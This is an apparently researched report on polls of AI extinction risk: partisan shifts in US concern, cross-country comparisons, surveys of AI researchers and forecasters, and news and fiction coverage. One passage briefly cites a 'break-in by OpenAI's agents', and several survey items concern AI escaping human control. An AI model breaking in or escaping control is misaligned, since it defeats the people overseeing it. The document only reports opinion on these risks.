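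The share of people telling Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI went from 51 percent in August 2024 to 50 percent in June 2025. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share telling YouGov that AI would affect society negatively rose by 13 points. Both results can be right. Someone whose concern is 6 out of 10 and whose excitement is 4 tells Pew that they are more concerned than excited. If their concern rises to 9, they give Pew the same answer, but they may well switch from telling YouGov that AI's effects are neutral to saying they are negative.

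Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a similar shift within a nearly unchanged total. In its poll of early 2026, almost nine in ten voters expected AI to change the way people live a lot or some, about as many as two years earlier. But the share who said "a lot" had risen from 43 percent in 2023 to 53 percent.

YouGov and Pew also ask about different things. YouGov recorded its lowest level of concern about the end of humanity at the end of 2024, but Pew's results from before and after that date barely differ. A person can stop thinking about extinction and still dislike having to use a chatbot to correct an electricity bill.

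A total can also stay flat because large groups move in opposite directions. That has happened in Pew's series since 2023.

### How the parties changed places

| Year | All adults more concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

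Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. In 2023 concern rose almost equally in both parties, by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. It then fell by ten points among Republicans and rose by ten among Democrats. Because the two groups are similar in size, overall concern hardly changed.

Most of this change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern did not change significantly among moderate and conservative Democrats or among moderate and liberal Republicans.

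According to YouGov, concern about AI causing human extinction rose among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026. Among conservatives it barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. Conservatives seem to have become more comfortable with AI in daily life without becoming less concerned that it could end humanity.

The political gap in concern about extinction may be recent. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans were concerned, a four-point difference that is within the sampling error of almost ten points. The 17-point gap in September is between ideological groups instead of parties. Dividing people by ideology usually gives a sharper contrast, so it's unclear how much of that gap opened over the summer.

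### Party cues and rival explanations

The obvious explanation for the reversal is party cues, which are signals from politicians or allied media about what people like their followers think. Most people have no time to study AI policy, so when leaders take a clear position, it is a reasonable shortcut to adopt it if they trust those leaders and reject it if they don't. People who follow politics closely receive more of these signals, and people with strong party loyalties are more willing to accept them. If this explanation is right, opinion should move most among committed partisans, it should move after leaders have taken sides, and views on separate questions about AI should move together.

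The first and third predictions fit Pew's results well. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58 to 75 percent, while the share of Republicans went from 70 to 68 percent. Common Dreams reported that an Associated Press poll in September 2026 found about two-thirds of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. About four in ten Republicans were highly concerned.

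The timing is harder to reconcile with the theory. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and Donald Trump's rejection of a slowdown both date from September 2026, but the gap between the parties had already closed by June 2025. If cues caused the change, they must have been earlier and more diffuse. Trump's return to office in January 2025, with an administration that favoured fast AI development, could plausibly explain the change that year, but it can't explain the four-point fall among Republicans between 2023 and 2024.

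Prominent figures on the right have also sent mixed cues. Trump backs fast development, but his former strategist Steve Bannon appeared alongside Sanders at a Washington forum in September 2026 that called for a much stronger response to AI. This could help explain why conservatives' concern about extinction stayed level instead of falling sharply. The explanation is somewhat suspect, though, because mixed cues can be made to fit almost any result.

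The most direct evidence on how liberals and conservatives respond to warnings is a message test by the research firm Engagious (2026). The firm told respondents that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. That is consistent with people judging a message by its source, but none of the three men is a party politician, and conservatives might have found the same argument weak from anyone. A better test would show everyone the same statement, attributed at random to a Democrat or a Republican.

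Fear of job losses is the main rival explanation. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI.

Fear for one's own job has hardly grown since 2023. In YouGov's surveys, 35 percent of workers were concerned in July 2023 about losing their job, hours or pay to AI, and 36 percent were in April 2026. It may have dipped in between, as MarketingProfs reported that 72 percent of respondents in the late 2024 survey were not concerned, so at most 28 percent were. Concern about extinction was at its lowest in the same survey, so job insecurity may have influenced it, or a general mood about AI may have moved both. Neither possibility explains why the parties moved apart. Expectations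 about the national job market did diverge, but that needs explaining too, since Democrats' expectations worsened by 17 points while Republicans' hardly changed, although both groups live in the same economy. Democrats might be more likely to work in offices where AI is arriving first, but in that case moderate Democrats should also have become more concerned, and Pew found no significant change among them.

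A related possibility is that Democrats have turned against the companies more than the technology. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 54 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans were very concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies. The gap was 17 points for AI replacing jobs, but only three points for AI ending the human race. People who distrust the companies may gradually come to believe worse things about their products, including that AI could kill everyone. The gap over extinction did appear after the others, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two surveys that used different political categories.

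Events such as the warnings of 2023 and the incidents of 2026 can explain why concern rises, but not why it falls in only one party. The 2023 warnings affected both parties, as one would expect if the news arrived before leaders had taken sides. By 2026 the public was already divided, and the same incident may have confirmed liberals' suspicions while conservatives heard their president call the warnings a hoax.

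Some of the shift may also come from people changing parties. Pew and YouGov compare groups whose membership changes over time. If enthusiasts for AI became Republicans after 2023, Republicans' average concern would fall even if nobody changed their mind about AI. Fox News found that 61 percent of Republicans under 45 considered AI useful in their daily lives, compared with 47 percent of all voters, so the party does contain a group of enthusiasts. To measure the effect of party switching, a pollster would have to report how the same people answered in both years.

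Party cues explain more of the pattern than any of these rival explanations, mainly because they account for why attitudes changed most among people furthest to the left and right. The evidence is still circumstantial. Distrust of technology companies could have produced much of the same pattern, and politicians may have followed their voters as well as led them.

### Polls with a small or opposite gap

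American opinion on AI looks much less partisan in several recent polls. CBS News reported in September 2026 that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". In the Politico poll from the same week, which Blaze Media reported by 2024 presidential vote, 17 percent of people on the right and the same share on the left thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity. Including people who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 61 percent on the right and 72 percent on the left.

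The Clearer Thinking study of October 2025 found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its statistical model, which included several personal characteristics, explained only 8 percent of the differences in concern between people. The study had only 403 respondents, so it could easily have missed a moderate political gap. It took place a few months after Pew had found the parties about equally concerned.

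A Fox News poll that ended on 2 March 2026 found the opposite of the reversal. In it, 52 percent of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 58 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of very conservative voters. These figures are a reason not to treat loss of control to AI as a liberal cause. Fear of being controlled differs from fear of being killed, and may come more easily to people who already worry about distant elites running their lives.

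Later that September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a 24-point gap, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Polls differ partly because some count only the strongest answers while others include milder ones. In the April survey, Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about jobs, but only two points more likely to be at least somewhat concerned. Most people in both parties are uneasy about AI, and the parties differ more in how strongly they feel than in whether they are concerned at all.

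### Differences between countries

Wording affects comparisons between countries as much as comparisons over time. On 10 September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people in Britain whether human extinction from AI was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. Someone could call a 2 percent chance realistic and still not worry about it, so the answers aren't comparable with the American series on concern.

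British opinion seems to have moved in the same direction as American opinion that month. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings about the technology, although AI's impact is a much broader subject than extinction. Britons were already wary in April 2026, when a King's College London survey of 2,000 people found that 39 percent thought AI was not positive for humanity and 48 percent would rather avoid AI-based technologies. In the same month, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative, but the questions differ too much to show which country is more pessimistic.

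YouGov has asked people in several Western countries an identically worded question about possible causes of human extinction. Between 9 and 16 percent in each country chose robots or AI, while 53 to 65 percent chose nuclear war. The United States was at the top of the range for AI, with 16 percent in August 2025. This fits YouGov's wider finding that people in English-speaking countries are more negative about AI than western Europeans. But in every country nuclear war led AI by at least 37 points, a much larger gap than the differences between countries over AI.

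Dutch respondents mentioned AI more often than Americans did in the Existential Risk Observatory's open-ended surveys, so Americans are not always the most worried.

All of these countries are wealthy Western democracies, so the results don't show what people in China or India think. Most of the results also measure opinion at only one point in time. Pollsters could test the party explanation better if they asked YouGov's question about the end of the human race as often in Britain, Germany and India as they do in the United States. If concern rose similarly among left-wing voters in countries where the right had not embraced AI, that would be evidence against American party cues being the main cause.

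## Surveys that ask experts and the public the same questions

When experts and the public answer the same survey questions about AI, the public usually sees more risk and less benefit, and rates extinction as more likely where the questions mention it. This contradicts the common claim that experts are alarmed while the public is not. The claim does hold for some experts, mainly those who work on AI safety, but most AI researchers work on other things.

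### What AI researchers say about extinction

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors of AI papers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In that paper's own survey, an audience at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent to a similar question.

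AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024, before the incidents and warnings of 2026, and published it in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents gave a median answer of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent on the same question, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Opinion probably moved less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 as soon as half the respondents say 10 or more. According to DailyAI, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent already did in 2023, depending on the question.

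As with the public's estimates, a minority of very high answers pulled the mean well above the median. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more, and the mean was 18.2 percent. If the 49 percent who answered below 10 averaged 3, and the 25 percent who answered between 10 and 25 averaged 13, the remaining 26 percent must have averaged (18.2 − 0.49 × 3 − 0.25 × 13)/0.26 ≈ 52 percent. They would account for about three-quarters of the mean, so the mean mostly reflects how many researchers are very worried.

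All of these numbers cover a wider outcome than extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents place on everyone dying. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

### Who answers, and how the question affects them

Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took the survey in 2023, and 10 percent did in 2024. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate worry. Grace doubts that this matters much. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects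 of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have taken part because the subject worried them.

Any remaining bias would have to be very large to remove the concern altogether. Suppose researchers who put the chance at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. If x is their true share, then 2x/(2x + 1 − x) = 0.51, which gives x ≈ 0.34. The median would fall below 10 percent, but about a third of researchers would still put the chance at 10 percent or more. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws its list from.

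Experts' answers depend on wording, as the public's do. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the extinction question. The version about humans being unable to control AI had a median answer of 10 percent, twice that of the general version, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Describing how a disaster could happen may make it easier to imagine. Forecasts of when machines will be able to do people's work also vary with wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a difference of more than 69 years in AI Impacts' results between two ways of asking.

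The format of the answer could matter even more. Grace cites a 2023 study that gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered the usual way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that she knows of only one study that found this effect, and that a person who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. Her reply is a reasonable defence of the median, but it doesn't establish which format gets closer to what people believe.

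In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for probabilities at all, arguing that such questions hide the uncertainty and variety of researchers' views. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use and 8.8 percent for misinformation. Another 4 percent named alignment and control (keeping AI systems in line with human values), and 1 percent named human disempowerment. Adding both to existential risk gives a total of at most 8.4 percent.

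O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the focus on extinction. It corrects the impression that researchers worry most about extinction, but it doesn't show that they think extinction is improbable. Like the voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher, researchers can take the danger seriously and still worry more about misinformation. The survey also had a low response rate of about 4 percent, with 4,260 usable responses from 99,516 invitations.

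### Experts and the public on the same scale

Separate surveys of the public and AI researchers suggest that the public considers extinction from AI more likely. In June 2023, a Rethink Priorities survey found that the median American adult put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15 percent. Four months later, the median among AI researchers was 5 percent, even though their question covered a wider outcome and had no deadline, both of which should have raised their estimate.

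*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 authors from the top three machine-learning conferences and 400 registered American voters. Both groups used sliders to rate how likely each of 18 scenarios was in the next decade or two, and how large its impact would be. The scenarios ranged from lost privacy and financial meltdown to the collapse of civilization and human extinction.

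Voters rated the scenarios as both more likely and more damaging than experts did. For the existential scenarios (an AI dystopia, collapse and extinction), the difference in likelihood was 0.656 in the study's statistical model. If the model used the logit scale, which is standard for this kind of data, voters' odds were e^0.656, or about 1.9, times experts' odds. Where experts gave an average of 10 percent, voters would give about 18 percent. Both groups rated existential scenarios as much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging.

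Voters also wanted slower development than experts did. But although voters were more afraid of AI, about 26 percent of them would leave most of the risk management to the companies making it, compared with about 15 percent of experts.

The expert sample was small and unusual. The researchers emailed 8,000 people, and 118 completed the survey. The subject line mentioned societal-scale AI risks, which would tend to attract people who already cared about them, though a $50 gift card probably attracted others. If the sample leaned towards worried experts, the real gap between experts and voters would be larger. The voter sample was also small. After weighting, with a design effect of 2.8, its 396 usable responses were about as informative as 141 from a simple random sample.

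*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 German adults. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They judged how likely each scenario was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The paper converts the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100, where a likelihood of −100 means that the scenario will not happen.

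| Scenario: within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Overall value, experts | Overall value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −80.8 | −43.4 |
| escapes human control | −24.2 | 18.1 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| monitors private life | 61.1 | 55.6 | −66.7 | −50.6 |
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | −92.1 | −66.1 |
| improves health | 69.3 | 19.7 | 56.0 | 23.8 |
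| Average of all 71 | 25.2 | 12.7 | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Experts expected more from AI in general than the public did, but were far more confident that it would not destroy humanity. Their ratings also varied more across scenarios than the public's. On average, the public expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but experts did not.

Ordinary Germans probably find the destruction of humanity more plausible than experts do, but by less than the table suggests. They rated its overall value at −43.4, which is less bad than their rating of AI monitoring their private lives. Few people can really believe that, so some respondents were probably clicking carelessly, avoiding the ends of the scale or not taking the scenario seriously. If those habits explain why the public's value rating was only 54 percent as extreme as the experts', they would also shrink a likelihood rating of −76 to about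 −41. The public's actual likelihood rating of −19.8 is still well above that. On average, only about 25 experts rated each scenario, and over half of the expert sample described themselves as well-informed or as having basic knowledge instead of as experts.

Experts and the public differ most clearly when asked about AI in general. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison, 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to Portfolio. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, and found that 9 percent of researchers and 28 percent of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those working in Britain gave broadly similar answers. Despite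 their greater optimism, the experts in Pew's survey wanted more regulation of AI, as did the public.

### Which experts?

The people journalists call AI experts include machine-learning researchers, AI safety specialists, company heads and professional forecasters. Their estimates of extinction risk differ from one another more than the public's differ from the average researcher's.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought some of these groups together for a tournament and published the results in July 2023. It recruited specialists in each risk and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on earlier forecasting questions. The organisers had them debate in teams and offered prizes for accuracy, hoping that their forecasts would converge. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the forecasts did not converge,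 and the specialists predicted higher risks than the superforecasters in most categories.

In the tournament, domain experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, while superforecasters put it at 2.13 percent. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000, so these are not estimates of extinction. The gap was proportionally larger for 2030, when experts put the chance at 0.35 percent and superforecasters at 0.01 percent, a 35-fold difference.

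There are reasons to trust both superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters have been right about elections and wars, whose outcomes are known within months, but nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes decades away. Domain experts know the technology better, although people who already fear AI are more likely to specialise in its risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, matched 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 worried participants.

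People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders and thinkers in that field was a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

| Group | What they estimated | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, tournament published 2023 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
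| Domain experts, same tournament | Same | 12% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, December 2024 | Same | 10% |
| Existential-risk specialists, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| American adults, Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Extinction by 2100 | 15% |

The questions differ, so the table shows only a rough order. The public's figure falls between those of ordinary AI researchers and existential-risk specialists. Both researchers' and the public's answers have been steady when surveys repeated the same wording. Researchers' median estimates in AI Impacts' surveys stayed close to 5 percent on most versions of the question from 2016 to 2023, and answers to Pew's question to the public about concern and excitement have been just as steady since 2023. The medians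 therefore don't show that researchers' estimates are steadier than the public's.

Experts quoted in the news tend to be at the high end of expert estimates of extinction risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a deadline. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers who learn about expert opinion from such quotations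 would understandably overestimate how worried the typical AI researcher is.

Surveys with alarming headlines can also concern disasters much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that caused losses on that scale would count.

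### Does the public know too little?

One explanation for the gap is that the public lacks information. If so, people who know more about AI should be less worried. Brauner and colleagues cite studies in which computer science students saw less risk in AI than the general public did, and in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more. However, they also cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier.

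The results may conflict because they involve different kinds of knowledge. Knowing how a chatbot works can make it less mysterious, while extinction can seem more plausible to people who know the argument for it. In AI Impacts' sample, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not. A weaker source, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), reports that only 21 percent of surveyed experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources. The experts least familiar with safety theory were the least worried, but that does not show that reading about the theory caused the worry, because worried people have more reason to read about it.

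The public also expects slower progress than experts do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same forecasting questions. The public predicted less progress than the experts on 71 percent of forecasts, according to Portfolio. Telling people what experts expect would therefore mean telling them to expect more powerful AI, which might not reassure them.

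### Do experts have more to gain?

The other explanation is that experts are more optimistic because they benefit from AI, work with it every day or chose the field because they believed in it. If so, the two groups should disagree more about benefits than about harms, as O'Donovan and colleagues found. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the British public. But both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. In Brauner and colleagues' study, the two groups' averages differed by about 20 points for benefit and 15 for risk.

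Financial interest explains less. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But when AI Impacts divided its 2023 sample by employer, researchers in industry and in universities both gave median probabilities of at least 5 percent for extinction or similar outcomes. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies that AI would start improving itself explosively. So the people with the most to gain from AI were more likely to expect a development that many consider dangerous.

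Differences in age and gender may explain part of the gap between experts and the public. In Brauner and colleagues' study, 78 percent of the experts were men and their median age was 36.5, while the public sample was about half women with a median age of 51. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' experts were also younger and more often male than their voters. If women or older people are more wary of AI, experts would seem less worried than the public even if knowing about AI made no difference. The main comparisons in both studies do not adjust for age or gender.

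Experts are also more likely to see AI as both dangerous and useful. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 40.9 percent of them as seeing high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 percent of the public, according to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues. Brauner and colleagues found that German adults who saw more risk tended to see much less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among experts, at −0.30.

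This may help explain why researchers who give substantial odds of catastrophe don't all want to slow down. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34 percent said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34 percent preferred a slower pace. Support for slowing may have grown since then. In a poll of 103 researchers in early October 2026, almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop included in the total. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is about ten points even for a random sample. In the poll that Playtech described, 30.4 percent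 thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

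## News coverage and fiction about AI, and their link to public fear

Most people hear about the risk of extinction from AI through news, social media and films rather than surveys of AI researchers. In September 2026 they heard about it often. A post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yet extinction was a minor theme in most of the earlier coverage that researchers have counted. That includes coverage from the first half of 2026, when 45 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about it. The amount of coverage may therefore explain part of the fear, but not all of it.

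### Three ways coverage could affect opinion

In 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw proposed agenda setting, the idea that the more coverage an issue gets, the more important people think it is. People can only attend to a few issues at once, so a month of heavy AI coverage should make AI seem more important to them and some other issue less so. More people would then name AI as a top issue, but the theory doesn't imply that they would think extinction more likely, since someone can decide that AI matters and still reject the warnings.

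The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in the early 1970s that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which they called availability. This misleads people about events that are rare but heavily reported, such as plane crashes. Human extinction has never happened, so the nearest examples are films and much smaller incidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents. If availability matters here, a vivid story should raise people's estimates of the risk more than a dry statistic. That would fit AI Impacts' finding that researchers gave higher probabilities when the question described humans losing control.

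Roger Kasperson and his co-authors proposed a broader framework in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). Information about a hazard passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, activists, government agencies and friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it, and strengthens or weakens the message before passing it on. People act on what they hear, and the effects can spread far beyond the original hazard through boycotts, lawsuits, new regulation or distrust of a whole industry. Stations can also play a hazard down, leaving people with little concern about something that kills many.

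The September warnings are easy to describe in these terms. Coxon posted, and X users spread the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with him. Axios considered this the moment the warning became far more explosive. Journalists covered it, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for other senators. But the framework is much easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because a researcher can call any rise in concern amplification and any fall attenuation. To test the framework, researchers would have to predict which stations will strengthen a message, and for which audience.

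### How often extinction appears in AI news

The longest historical record is Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI. Three online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked any specific hopes or fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period.

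The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s, but from a very low level. The workers who marked paragraphs for Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in thirty years, equal to less than 3 percent of the paragraphs. This count may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if even one worker marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs had been marked by mistake.

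*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. About 9 percent raised unforeseen risks or a technology running out of control, though the two groups may overlap. Over half discussed shortcomings in how well AI worked.

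In June 2023, amid that year's warnings about AI, TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, as Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls. One cover is a poor guide to coverage as a whole, though. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analysed 6,006 articles published by 500 outlets between January and June 2026 for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for businesses. AI as an existential threat is one of the 16 narratives about AI that CARMA tracks, but it was not among the top four. Those were that AI makes people productive, that it needs guardrails, that it is a trusted partner, and that countries are in an arms race over it. These figures end before September, so they don't measure the size of the later surge.

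The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) describes four narratives distinguished by Fabrizio Gilardi and his colleagues. One is a warning about systems beyond human control, and another is about present harms such as deepfakes. The third, effective accelerationism, is the view that faster development will solve more problems than it causes. The fourth is an attempt to balance risks and benefits. Counting "negative" articles would hide some of these distinctions, because articles about deepfakes and extinction are both negative but support different policies.

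*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) looked for themes, without choosing them in advance, in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. A computer model placed words that appear in similar contexts close together, and the researchers labelled the resulting clusters. One Twitter cluster, labelled "existential risk", included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out".

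Anthis and colleagues also interviewed AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Interviewees who discussed moral questions tended to stress either AI's benefits or its risks, rarely both, and their emphasis usually matched whether they wanted development to speed up or slow down. One said that when he hears words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely". The interviewees were recruited through LinkedIn events, so the interviews show how some professionals argue and can't be used to measure public opinion.

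### Tone and sources

North American news is unusually cautious about AI, largely because it is negative about most subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to extract the moral of articles about AI from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between 2022 and September 2024, and included 4,000 articles on other subjects for comparison. In North America, the estimated chance that an article was negative was 33 percent for AI and 41 percent for other subjects. In the other regions, it was 13 to 15 percent for AI.

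Cautionary morals were 15 points more common in North American AI news than elsewhere, but only 5 points more common after Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative sentiment. The adjustment may remove too much, since worry about AI can itself make an article negative. Still, AI news was less negative than these newspapers' other coverage, which counts against the idea that American journalists single out AI for alarm. The cautionary category also covers ethics and regulation, so most of these morals probably don't concern extinction.

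The tone of coverage depends heavily on whom journalists quote. This table shows Vicsek and colleagues' results for 2021–2022. One article can cite several kinds of source.

| Source cited | Articles (of 208) | Mostly about costs | Mostly about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Expert outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| Government or politician | 35 | 63% | 14% |
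| Former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Activist | 8 | 88% | 13% |

Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71 percent were mostly positive, compared with 12 percent of articles that cited no such people. Part of this difference must come from the choice of topic, since reporters call the company for a story about a product launch and critics of surveillance for a story about surveillance.

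Chief executives remained the dominant voices in AI news in the first half of 2026, making up almost half of all commentators, and their coverage was the most positive, according to Sanchis. Yet the public ranked them among the least trusted sources on AI, and academics as the most trusted. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* finds more support in research for the complaint that journalists repeat the industry's claims too readily than for many technologists' complaint of relentless stories about "killer robots".

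### What films and novels contribute

It is natural to suspect that films such as *Terminator* created the fear, but there is surprisingly little evidence either way.

The best-known survey is *Scary Robots* (2019), by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal. They presented a nationally representative British sample with eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. The idea that AI would become more powerful than humans was among the best known, behind those about automation. Only two narratives, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The survey shows that people know these stories and find many of them worrying, but it doesn't show that the stories caused their worry.

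*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (Young and Carpenter, 2018) found that Americans who had seen a larger number of frightening films about armed AI were also more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people choose their own films, so the association could reflect their existing tastes and attitudes. Opposing a weapon is also different from believing that AI will end humanity.

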